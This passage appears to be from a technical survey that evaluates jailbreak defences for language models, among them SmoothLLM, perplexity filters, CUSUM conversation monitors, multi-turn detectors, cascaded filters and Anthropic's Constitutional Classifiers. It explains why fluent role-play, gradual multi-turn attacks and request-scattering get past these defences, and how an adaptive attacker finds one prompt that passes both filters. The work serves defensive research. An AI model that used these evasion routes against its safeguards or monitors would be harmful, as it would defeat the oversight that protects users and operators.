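In the first case, GuardNet masks about 40% of the harmless tokens and the protected model receives 37 of the original 100 tokens. In the second, it masks about 15% of the harmless tokens and the model receives 69. The first case fits GuardNet's own accuracy, while the second would require an accuracy of about 87%.

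These estimates are also rough because the paper doesn't make clear whether the token scores include harmless prompts. If they do, some of the wrongly marked tokens belong to prompts that the prompt network would have passed unchanged, and the damage to flagged prompts would differ from these estimates.

The loss function may be partly responsible for the excess marking. Adversarial tokens don't need a weight of 19 or 50 if they make up 44% of the text. With γ set to zero for simplicity, a weight of 50 would lead the network to score a token at about 85% when it has only a 10% chance of being adversarial. A well-chosen threshold can compensate, but a recall of 91% with a precision of 64% suggests that the network still marks tokens too readily.

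Forough and colleagues did not send the masked prompts to Llama 2 and check the answers, so they report neither an attack success rate nor a measure of how useful the answers are after masking. The token scores alone don't show that GuardNet's repairs make a prompt safe. *GraphShield*, a detector that builds graphs from the protected model's internal signals, does report attack success rates, as low as 1.9%.

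On the LLM-Fuzzer data, the prompt network caught 99.6% of the attacks with essentially no false alarms, so there was no reason to repair flagged prompts rather than block them. Masking sends the rest of each attack to the model, including any part of [forbidden request] labelled harmless.

Repair makes more sense than blocking for the financial news, because removing an extraction attempt leaves a sentence that the application can still process, while blocking would refuse about one harmless sentence in nine. Masking would spare those users if the token network didn't mask their text. The paper doesn't report the share of tokens it masks in harmless prompts that the prompt network has wrongly flagged, which would help show whether this is the case.

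## Fluent and multi-turn attacks that leave no marked tokens

GuardNet's masks were least accurate on LLM-Fuzzer's long role-plays. Locating the adversarial tokens is even harder when a user writes the whole jailbreak as one coherent story, because no group of tokens can be separated from the rest as the attack. The sentences are also grammatical, so parsing them reveals nothing unusual.

Most defences against optimised suffixes depend on some property that such a story lacks.

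| Defence | What it relies on | What happens with fluent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-Check | The attack is a short span, and cutting it leaves the bare request | Cutting the end of a story leaves the rest of the story |
| Perplexity filter | The attack is improbable text | The prompt is as probable as other prose |
| SmoothLLM | A few changed characters break the attack | The model understands the story despite the errors |
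| Self-denoised smoothing | Deleting words and filling the gaps removes the attack | The rest of the story shows which words are missing |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewording breaks the attack but keeps harmless requests intact | The attack is in the meaning, which rewording preserves |
| Conversation monitor | Some messages in an attack look more suspicious than ordinary ones | Each message looks harmless |

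Pratap and colleagues audited these six defences in 2026. For each one, they predicted what the results would look like if fluent attacks broke its assumption, and they say they fixed these predictions before inspecting the data. For Erase-and-Check, they predicted that erasing more of the prompt would make no difference.

### Editing the prompt and taking a vote

SmoothLLM is the defence behind the random edits that made GCG fail more than 99% of the time. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, describe the procedure:

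1. The software makes N copies of the prompt and changes a fixed share of the characters in each copy at random.
2. The protected model answers every copy.
3. A judge labels each answer as harmful or harmless.
4. If more than half the answers are harmful, the software returns one of the harmful ones. Otherwise it returns a harmless one.

The last step may seem strange, since an operator who trusted the judge could simply withhold every harmful answer. The vote is there because the edits should make most copies of an attack fail. If α is the probability that the edits disarm one copy, the probability of stopping the attack is

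P(stopped) = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where t runs from N/2, rounded up, to N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, the vote stops 99% of attacks if α is 0.8, 62% if α is 0.5 and only 3% if α is 0.2. It therefore strengthens edits that usually work and weakens edits that usually don't.

Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix stops working once k of its characters have changed. Their attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including 95 in the suffix. Changing 10% of the characters means 16 changes, about nine of them in the suffix. If five are enough to break it, α is close to 1. In their tests, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both.

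The same edits leave about 59% of five-letter words intact (0.9⁵) and put at least one wrong character in the others. People and large language models can usually still read such text. Unlike an optimised suffix, which needs nearly its exact tokens, a story works as long as the model can follow it. In that case α is close to zero, and the vote returns roughly what the model would have answered to the unedited prompt.

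Some fluent attacks are more fragile than this. Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. PAIR needs only one success, so some of its prompts may have worked by luck and would often fail on a second attempt even without edits, whereas jailbreaks that people share publicly have probably worked many times.

### Rewriting the prompt

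*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random edits with rewrites that preserve the meaning, such as paraphrases, summaries and translations. A small trained network chooses which rewrites to use for each prompt. Self-denoised smoothing instead hides some tokens in each copy and has the protected model fill the gaps. Both methods then take a vote across the copies. The audit used seven copies for each method and hid 30% of the tokens for self-denoised smoothing.

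Pratap and colleagues argue that neither method can work on fluent jailbreaks, because a faithful rewrite keeps the attack and a model that fills gaps in a role-play will rebuild it. This is convincing for gap-filling and close paraphrases, but less so for summaries. A summary could drop the persona and the story and leave only [forbidden request], which the model may well refuse. SAID does this deliberately, and it greatly reduced the harm from jailbreaks. The outcome therefore depends on which parts of the meaning a rewrite keeps.

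*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a later method in the same family and claims that it resists both adaptive and established attacks. The audit did not include this method.

### Six defences against 100 public jailbreaks

The audit's single-turn prompts came from a collection drawn from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord. Pratap and colleagues ran 100 of them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and used Llama-Guard-3-8B to judge the answers. The table gives the attack success rate for each single-turn defence.

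| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
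| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% | 10.66% | 16.00% | 11.53% |

No defence had nearly as large an effect as SmoothLLM had on GCG. As predicted, Erase-and-Check gave the same mean of 13.16% whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. At 50%, it removed 198 tokens on average, far more than any suffix in the earlier tests contained. The perplexity filter flagged none of its 3,000 records.

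Those 3,000 records are weaker evidence than 3,000 independent tests would be, because they come from 100 prompts, each tested against six models and five thresholds. A prompt that passes the strictest threshold also passes the other four. If the filter always uses the same model to measure perplexity, a prompt's score doesn't depend on which model the filter protects, so the result amounts to 100 prompts that all stayed under one threshold. It still agrees with Alon and Kamfonas, whose classifier missed all 23 hand-written jailbreaks in its test set. The audit's full set of 13,800 records includes similar repetition.

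Four of the six models included in the mean had an attack success rate of zero without a defence, so no defence could improve them. On the other two, Phi-4 and Granite, the average success rate was 40% without a defence, 31.5% with either Erase-and-Check or the perplexity filter, 32% with self-denoised smoothing, 43.5% with SmoothLLM and 47.25% with semantic smoothing.

### Differences that the defences cannot explain

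Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences can make a model less safe. Their main example is SmoothLLM, which raised attack success on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. They suggest that the random errors it adds to the prompt disturb the wording that triggers a refusal but leave the request readable.

But Phi-4's rate also fell from 24% to 11% under the perplexity filter, which supposedly never flagged anything. A filter that passes every prompt unchanged can't lower the attack success rate. If each rate is based on 100 prompts, the usual χ² test gives 5.9 for this fall and 4.6 for the rise with SmoothLLM. The statistical evidence for the unexplained fall is therefore at least as strong as the evidence for the rise that the audit attributes to SmoothLLM.

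The paper says that another 803 records "get filtered through the token-ratio heuristic" without any signal above the threshold, which might explain the fall, but the wording is unclear. If the heuristic blocked these records, the defence stopped more than a quarter of the records, and the headline figure of zero detections is misleading. If the heuristic let them through, Phi-4's improvement remains unexplained.

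Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter either block a prompt or pass it unchanged, so they should never make an attack more likely to succeed. Yet the attack success rate rose from 0% to 11% for DeepSeek-R1 with Erase-and-Check, and from 0% to 5% for Gemma with the perplexity filter. Pratap and colleagues count 11 cases in which a defence raised the rate, and five of them involve these two filters. Random variation in the answers may explain the small increases, but it is unlikely to turn 0 successes in 100 into 11, so the runs probably differed in some other way.

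SmoothLLM's vote could also raise the rate of harmful answers even without the edits. If a prompt draws a harmful answer from Phi-4 70% of the time, harmful answers would be the majority in 85% of votes over ten unedited copies. For a prompt that works 30% of the time, the vote would reduce the rate to 5%. A control that voted over unedited copies would separate this effect from the effect of the edits.

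The Erase-and-Check results don't fit the procedure either. The defence is supposed to block a prompt if the filter flags even one shortened version of it. In 283 of 1,800 records, every shortened version counted as unsafe, yet Pratap and colleagues describe 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defence missed. If "unsafe" means that the filter flagged the text, the defence should have blocked all 91, which would reduce the attack success rate from 13.16% to about 8%. If "unsafe" refers to the model's answers, the audit tested a different procedure from the published one.

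Self-denoised smoothing lowered Granite's rate by 28 points, twice the size of SmoothLLM's 14-point rise on Phi-4, which the paper calls the largest effect of any single-turn defence. The drop on Granite is also much less likely to be chance. Self-denoised smoothing may have protected that model, although 43 of the method's 600 runs ended in errors.

The judge, Llama Guard, adds more uncertainty. Three people checked some of its labels, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with it. Robey and colleagues warn that some judges count a confused answer to a garbled prompt as a jailbreak, which would make SmoothLLM look worse than it is. Llama Guard may not make that mistake, but the audit doesn't rule it out.

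Some prompts may also have been unable to draw a harmful answer in one turn. The one prompt that the paper prints in full sets up a cast of experts who answer any question, then asks the model for a short reply if it has understood. A model that played along would only confirm that it had understood, and the judge would find nothing harmful. The four models with a rate of zero may therefore not have refused every prompt, although the paper says they did.

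The evidence is good enough to conclude that these defences stop fluent jailbreaks less reliably than they stop GCG, but not that any of them makes a model less safe. The attackers in the audit didn't know about the defences, so an adaptive attacker would probably do at least as well.

### Adding up weak evidence over a conversation

Against multi-turn decomposition, a conversation monitor can add up small amounts of evidence from separate messages. The audit used the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. If sᵢ is the harm score after message i, the evidence from that message is

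ℓᵢ = log [ P(sᵢ | attack) / P(sᵢ | harmless) ]

The monitor keeps a running total that starts at zero:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

It raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold h. The example uses h = 3 and two invented attacks. A ratio of 4 means the score is four times as common in attacks as in harmless conversations.

| Message | Ratio in a careless attack | G | Ratio in a careful attack | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
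| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.08 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.69 | 1/2 | 0 |

No single message in the careless attack would trigger an alarm, since even a ratio of 5 adds only 1.61, but the running total passes the threshold at the fourth message. The careful attack's total stays well below the threshold throughout.

The total can't go below zero, which stops users from building up credit. Without this limit, 20 harmless messages with a ratio of 1/2 would bring the total to −13.9, and a later attack would have to offset this deficit before the monitor reacted.

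Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case detection delay. The proof requires ℓ to be negative on average in harmless conversations and positive on average once an attack begins. If a user can keep every message as innocent as ordinary chat, ℓ does not become positive on average during the attack, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

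*SafeDream* (2026) makes the rule more sensitive to weak signals. It converts each risk score to log-odds, log [r/(1 − r)], and subtracts the average for harmless conversations. If that average corresponds to a risk of 5%, a message with a risk of 20% adds about 1.56, and two such messages pass a threshold of 3. This helps only if attack messages score at least slightly higher than harmless ones.

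The same rule can also be applied to the tokens of a single prompt. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* keeps a running total of a language model's uncertainty at each token, measured against a normal level. It estimates that the attack begins where the total was last zero. This might locate a readable optimised suffix, but a jailbreak written as one story has no such starting point.

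### The monitor that seldom raised an alarm

Pratap and colleagues ran 1,000 four-turn decomposition attacks on each model with the monitor in place.

| Model | Success of single prompts, no defence | Success of four-turn attacks | Conversations with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 75.7% | 12.7% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 56.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 34.9% | 17.9% |
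| Gemma 4 | 0% | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 5.0% | 0.6% |

Of the 6,000 conversations, 2,526 (42.10%) ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor flagged 306 of those (12.11%). It also flagged 523 of the other 3,474 (15.1%), which the paper calls false positives. By these figures, flagging the same number of conversations at random would have caught more jailbreaks.

However, "clean" here means that the attack failed. These conversations apparently came from the same attack runs, so an alarm in one of them may have correctly identified a malicious user. The 15.1% is therefore weak evidence of how often the monitor would interrupt harmless users. Alarms might also be more common in failed attacks because an openly suspicious message is more likely both to trigger the monitor and to make the model refuse.

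The paper doesn't make clear whether an alarm ended the conversation. If alarms did end conversations, some of the 523 "false positives" may be attacks that the monitor stopped in time. But even if every alarm were correct, the monitor flagged only 829 of 6,000 attacks, or 13.8%.

Pratap and colleagues report that the monitor's original developers achieved a defence success rate of 93% on their own benchmark. The original work did not specify a stopping rule, so the audit chose CUSUM and tested the monitor with it. A keyword scorer was used for half of the conversations and a language model for the other half, and the paper reports only the combined result. The keyword scorer would probably miss polite messages, so the language model may have done much better than 12%.

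The audit also has no four-turn attacks without the monitor, so its figures can't show how many attacks the monitor prevented. Its table lists the 42.10% as a rise of 28.8 points over the baseline, but the paper acknowledges that this baseline comes from single prompts. The figures do show that resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to another, since DeepSeek-R1 gave no harmful answers to the single prompts but did so in three-quarters of the longer conversations.

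### Newer detectors for whole conversations

Several detectors from 2026 learn how to combine messages instead of adding up separate scores. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, convert each user message to a list of numbers and feed the lists, one at a time, to a recurrent network. The network keeps a state h that summarises the conversation so far. In simplified form, each new message changes it by

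hₜ = (1 − zₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + zₜ · cₜ

where cₜ is a proposed new state and zₜ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of it to accept. Unlike a fixed sum, the network can learn which messages to remember. It takes 19 milliseconds per message and doesn't have to reread the conversation.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that summarises each message separately, then compares the summaries with a second network that can also use individual tokens. The researchers, who work for the security company Zscaler, trained the detector on 98,626 conversations. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests a detector called JDPI either on each message alone or on all the user's messages so far.

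In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) adapted GradSafe, which needs access to the protected model. GradSafe measures how the model's parameters would have to change to make a compliant answer more likely, and compares the direction of that change with the direction typical of harmful prompts. Sheta and colleagues applied it to windows of one or more messages and kept the highest score.

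| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | About 3.5% |
| Zscaler's detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, on Zscaler's test | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| JDPI, each message alone | 93.7% | 51.2% |
| JDPI, with the user's earlier messages | 95.8% | 22.0% |
| GradSafe, each message alone | 50.8% | 10% |

The 3.5% for DeepContext is an estimate from its precision and recall. JDPI's percentages are consistent with a test of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations, so its rates are less certain than Zscaler's, which come from 14,038 conversations.

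All of these results are much better than the audit's 12.11%, but none of the detectors was tested on the audit's conversations. Their tests may also be easier. More than half of the attacks in Zscaler's benchmark came from a generator, and the training data cover the same kinds of attack. In the DeepContext test, the attacks and most of the harmless conversations came from different datasets, with a median of seven turns for attacks and four for harmless chats. A network could use these differences to tell attacks from harmless chats. Neither team tested its detector against an attacker trying to evade it.

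Sheta and colleagues tested how much GradSafe's results depend on the choice of harmless conversations. With windows of three messages, its area under the curve was 0.98 when the harmless examples were short, polished chats generated by Gemini about subjects such as cooking and travel. The area fell to 0.76 with real conversations from WildChat. At a threshold where GradSafe flagged 8.7% of the generated chats, it flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak templates, so not all of those flags were wrong, but an operator could hardly use a filter that flags so many conversations.

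This is a reason to be cautious about *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), which reports an area under the curve of 0.993 on 240 eight-turn sessions from its own benchmark. Zscaler's false positive rate is more credible because about a third of its harmless conversations came from WildChat, although the paper gives no separate rate for them.

Results differ on whether giving a filter more history helps. Earlier messages helped JDPI, but GradSafe's area under the curve on WildChat fell from 0.81 with single messages to 0.74 with all messages joined. Albrethsen and colleagues tested four language models as guards and found that three did worse with the whole conversation than with the last five turns, and the fourth did no better. The likely reason is that harmless messages dilute the evidence. When Zscaler's researchers replaced their second network with a plain average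 over messages, recall fell from 92.1% to 75.6% and false positives rose to 4.6%. History seems to help when the detector can learn which parts of it to use.

Even the best choice of window failed against Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with general questions and gradually narrows them. Sheta and colleagues tested whether detectors could distinguish 149 successful Crescendo conversations from ordinary chats in WildChat. GradSafe did no better than guessing with single messages. With three-message windows, its area under the curve was 0.31, so it usually rated the attacks as safer than ordinary chats. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.15 with the same windows. The user's questions were formal and polite, and the harmful material appeared in the model's answers, which neither detector received.

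Zscaler's detector receives every answer in the conversation except the last, which gives it evidence that an input filter lacks. In its training data, however, a conversation is labelled a jailbreak if any answer contains harmful content, so some of its correct detections may come after the user already has part of what they wanted.

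## What the layers add to one another

Two filters are complementary when one catches attacks that the other misses, without adding more false alarms than the operator can accept. Their separate recall figures aren't enough to determine this, because two filters that each catch 80% of attacks may miss the same 20%.

### Either, both or a cascade

Suppose filter A misses 20% of attacks and flags 2% of harmless prompts, while filter B misses 30% of attacks and flags 3% of harmless prompts. The operator can block a prompt if either filter flags it, or only if both do. In a cascade, B examines only the prompts that A has flagged and makes the final decision, which blocks the same prompts as requiring both flags but runs B on fewer of them.

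If the misses are independent, both filters miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of attacks. In general, if the filters miss shares a and b of the attacks, the share M that both miss is in the range

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ M ≤ min(a, b)

which is 0 to 20% here. At 0, B catches every attack that A misses, and at 20% it catches none of them. The same reasoning gives the range for false alarms.

| Arrangement | Attacks missed, if independent | Possible range | Harmless prompts flagged, if independent | Possible range |
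|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A alone | 20% | – | 2% | – |
| Either flag blocks | 6% | 0–20% | 4.9% | 3–5% |
| Both flags needed, or cascade | 44% | 30–50% | 0.06% | 0–2% |

Real filters are usually somewhere between independence and complete overlap. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

M = ab + ρ · √( a(1 − a) · b(1 − b) )

With ρ = 0.5, both filters miss 15% of attacks, so B catches only a quarter of what A misses.

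B is worth adding only if it also works better than the simpler option of lowering A's threshold. If A alone could catch 90% of attacks while flagging 4.9% of harmless prompts, B would account for only 4 of the 14 points of extra recall.

DoubtProbe's two branches together reduced CodeAttack's success more than either did alone, but on PAIR they did no better than the semantic audit by itself. Either stage of the Yamaguchi tool can block a prompt, so their false alarms added up, reaching 14.4% in total.

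### When attacks are rare

If a share π of all prompts are attacks, the recall is R and the false positive rate is F, then

precision = πR / ( πR + (1 − π)F )

On financial news, where about half the prompts were attacks, the prompt network in *GuardNet* caught every attack with a precision of 90.3%, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 10.7%. At that rate, in a service with one attack per 1,000 prompts, the network would raise about 107 false alarms for every correct one, and its precision would fall below 1%.

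The next table applies filters A and B to a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. It assumes independent errors.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A alone | 800 | 19,980 | 3.8% |
| Either flag blocks | 940 | 49,351 | 1.9% |
| Both flags needed, or cascade | 560 | 599 | 48.3% |

Requiring both filters to flag a prompt removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets 440 attacks through. The benefit depends on the two filters' false alarms being independent, and they may well not be. For example, the same alarming words in a pharmacist's question about fatal doses could trigger both filters. If B also flagged every harmless prompt that A flagged, only 2.7% of the prompts flagged by both would be attacks, a lower share than with A alone.

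A cascade can avoid most of the lost recall if its first filter has a low threshold for flagging prompts. If the operator lowers A's threshold so that A misses only 2% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless prompts, the cascade misses about 31% of attacks, compared with 30% for B alone. B then has to examine only about a tenth of the traffic.

### A localiser behind a detector

GuardNet's token network runs only on flagged prompts, so it can't increase recall. It can even reduce protection, because under the published algorithm a flagged prompt reaches the model unchanged if the network marks no tokens in it.

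Locating adversarial tokens makes it possible to repair a prompt and to explain why it was flagged. Explanation may be more useful than repair when attacks are rare, because a reviewer who has to read 108 flagged prompts to find one attack could work faster with the suspicious words marked.

A localiser that runs on every prompt could add recall, but it needs a careful rule for deciding when marked tokens should flag the prompt. If it wrongly marks 1% of harmless tokens and its errors are independent, a harmless prompt of 50 tokens has a 39% chance of at least one mark. On GuardNet's own data, it could have added almost no recall, since the prompt network missed at most 0.4% of attacks.

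### Which layer catches which attack

Two studies tested several single defences on the same attacks before combining them. *AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used eight language models that are now old, and *SafeBehavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The table combines their results with those from earlier sections. Each arrow points from the attack success rate without the layer to the rate with it, and "untested" means none of the studies described so far gives a separate figure.

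| Attack | Intent of the whole prompt | Localisation | Perplexity | Grammar | Structure or wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | Intention Analysis: 100% → 39% on Llama 2, 44% → 2% on Qwen | Masks with an IoU of 0.88 or more | 44% → 0% on Qwen | 98.9% caught, but only together with perplexity | Summarising: 100% → 0% on Llama 2 |
| Hand-written role-play | Intention Analysis: 85% → 78% on Vicuna. GuardNet: 99.6% of altered templates caught | GuardNet's masks: F1 of 74.7% on altered templates | None of 23 caught | Untested | DoubtProbe's structural check: 42.8% → 42.3% |
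| Automatic rewriting (PAIR, Papillon) | DoubtProbe's semantic audit: 45.1% → 4.9% | Token Highlighter: 73% → 14%, averaged over six kinds of attack | 34% → 22% on Qwen, 24% → 28% on Mistral | Untested | DoubtProbe's structural check: 45.1% → 34.2% |
| Request split up in code | DoubtProbe's semantic audit: 15.2% → 8.7% | Untested | Untested | Untested | DoubtProbe's structural check: 15.2% → 0.4% |
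| System prompt extraction (PLeak) | GuardNet: 100% caught | GuardNet's masks: F1 of 90% to 91% | Untested | Not measured apart from the rest of GuardNet | Not measured apart from the rest of GuardNet |
| Multi-turn attack | Intention Analysis: 82% still succeed | Untested | Untested | Untested | 92.1% caught by Zscaler's detector, which compares messages |

The figures in a row mostly come from different models and prompts, so a difference between two columns may be unrelated to the layers. The localisation figures mostly measure how well a mask fits rather than whether an attack is caught.

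GuardNet's 99.6% score on role-play may partly reflect templates shared between its training and test data. The other role-play results are poor, so role-play is the most obvious gap in a filter that combines these layers.

Zhao and colleagues' perplexity results are doubtful too. A filter that can only block prompts can't raise Papillon's success rate on Mistral from 24% to 28%. Most of the published rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 prompts per attack, so the increase from 12 successes to 14 may be due to chance. The filter also computed perplexity with GPT-2 for both models, yet its false positive rate was 8% with Qwen and 2% with Mistral. If the harmless prompts were the same, the rates should have been equal.

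### AutoJailbreak's ensemble

In Lu and colleagues' ensemble, a language model first sorts prompts into harmless ones, attacks with an adversarial suffix and attacks that rely on meaning. Harmless prompts go straight to the protected model. For a suffix attack, the ensemble makes two edited versions of the prompt, one with its spelling corrected and one produced by a random-sampling method related to Erase-and-Check. For an attack that relies on meaning, it summarises the prompt and separately rewrites it after analysing its intent. The protected model answers both versions, a filter removes harmful answers, and a judge picks the answer that better addresses the user's query.

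The table gives attack success rates. The role-play prompts were hand-written, and the genetic search is an automated method that Lu and colleagues assembled from four earlier attacks.

| Attack and model | No defence | Spelling | Sampling | Intention Analysis | Summary | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Llama 2 | 100% | 3.6% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Role-play, Vicuna | 85.1% | 55.4% | 81.8% | 78.3% | 54.0% | 0.5% |
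| Genetic search, Vicuna | 99.0% | 52.1% | 56.2% | 83.3% | 15.6% | 1.1% |
| Genetic search, Qwen | 99.0% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 82.3% | 7.3% | 12.6% |

The ensemble failed on only 0.5% of role-play prompts. Unless the edits to the prompt worked much better inside the ensemble than alone, this is mostly due to its filter on the answers, a step that input filters lack. Intention Analysis alone failed on 78.3% of these prompts and summarising alone on 54.0%, so both must have failed on at least 32.3% (78.3 + 54.0 − 100). The same calculation gives a minimum of 37.2% for spelling and sampling.

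On Qwen, the ensemble did worse than summarising alone. The sorting step may have sent some attacks to the wrong pair of edits. The judge's instructions may also have led it to choose harmful answers that got past the answer filter, because they address the user's query better than refusals do. If so, an attack succeeds when either edit fails, and adding a second edit weakens the defence.

Summarising can also lead to off-topic answers, which attack success rates don't measure. On GPT-3.5, it reduced the success of another set of attack templates to 1.0%, but 82.6% of the answers were off topic. The ensemble reduced the off-topic share to 1.6%. The main experiments used 96 harmful requests and no harmless ones, so they don't show how often ordinary users would get a worse answer.

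### SafeBehavior's stages

SafeBehavior checks both the prompt and the answer. The protected model first summarises the user's request and blocks it if the intent is clearly harmful. If the request passes, the model writes an answer and scores it for harm from 0 to 1. The software withholds answers that score above 0.7, returns those below 0.3 and has the model rewrite the rest.

Zhao and colleagues tested the stages separately. The PPPI attack disguises a request as a policy file, and the IFSJ attack fills the prompt with invented examples of compliance.

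| Attack | Intent stage alone | Answer check alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPPI | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| Papillon | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| IFSJ | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| GCG and DeepInception | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On PPPI, the two stages clearly complement each other. However, Papillon succeeded 5% of the time on Qwen and 8% on Mistral against the full system, which adds the rewriting stage, compared with 1% against the two stages alone. Rewriting may leave some harmful content in answers that the two-stage version would have withheld, or the difference may be due to chance.

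Siege, a multi-turn attack, succeeded 14% of the time against the full system, compared with 82% against Intention Analysis and 96% against a defence that only asks the model to examine its answer. Checking answers therefore doesn't by itself explain the 14% rate.

The full system flagged none of the 150 harmless borderline prompts that Zhao and colleagues generated to test for false alarms. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%. At that rate, if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 21 would be real.

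The speed results also depend on how common attacks are. SafeBehavior was the fastest defence against GCG and DeepInception because its intent stage blocked most of those prompts immediately. Harmless prompts pass that stage and go on to the answer check, so a service with few attacks would run both stages on nearly every prompt. A cascade, by contrast, does extra computation only on flagged prompts.

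### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from written rules about permitted and forbidden content (the "constitution"). One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any token.

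Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with bounties of up to $15,000. On a random sample of their prompts, the attack success rate was about 14% with only the model's own safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the other layers had let through. This is good evidence that the layers complement one another, because the participants wrote these prompts to defeat the system. The 14% starting rate was low, probably because many participants had changed the question to get past the classifiers.

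However, the prototype raised an unacceptable number of false alarms, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to below 5%. It refused an additional 0.38% of real conversations (19 in a sample of 5,000) and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The two classifiers also shared a weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that scatter a request through harmless material, and others that produce answers whose meaning is clear only alongside the prompt. An attacker can combine the two so that neither the prompt nor the answer looks harmful by itself. Anthropic therefore replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt.

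The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, so Anthropic's next version was a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a classifier that uses roughly three times as much compute. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of the total compute, which matches (1/3)/(1/3 + 0.1).

The production version replaces the small classifier with a probe on the protected model's hidden states, which costs almost nothing. The probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system then decides by a weighted average of two scores:

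z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Averaging the two layers' scores lets a very high score from one outweigh a fairly low score from the other. But if the probe's score is too low to trigger the classifier, the exchange passes, so, as in any cascade, the second layer can't correct the first layer's misses.

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

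| System | Compute, relative to the older pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large and credible. The gain in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. The cascade was also tested in a separate round, with different questions and bounties.

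The refusal rates are low partly because few people ask about weapons of mass destruction. A filter for everything a chat service forbids would probably refuse more requests. Anthropic built, tested and reported on all four systems itself.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the overlap between layers directly. They set each classifier and each pair of classifiers to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, so a pair couldn't gain recall by raising more false alarms. The probe combined with one classifier stopped more attacks than two classifiers combined, although the two classifiers used more compute. The probe's scores also correlated less with the classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Layers that use different information seem to complement each other better than two similar classifiers, even when trained on the same data. The attacks predated the combination,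 though, so nobody had adapted them to it.

### Attackers who adapt

Whether two filters miss attacks independently depends on the set of attacks, which an adaptive attacker can change. If the filters independently miss 20% and 30% of attacks, a random attack has a 6% chance of passing both. Someone who tries 50 different attacks then has a 95% chance of finding at least one that passes. The attacker can then use only that one, and both filters will miss it every time.

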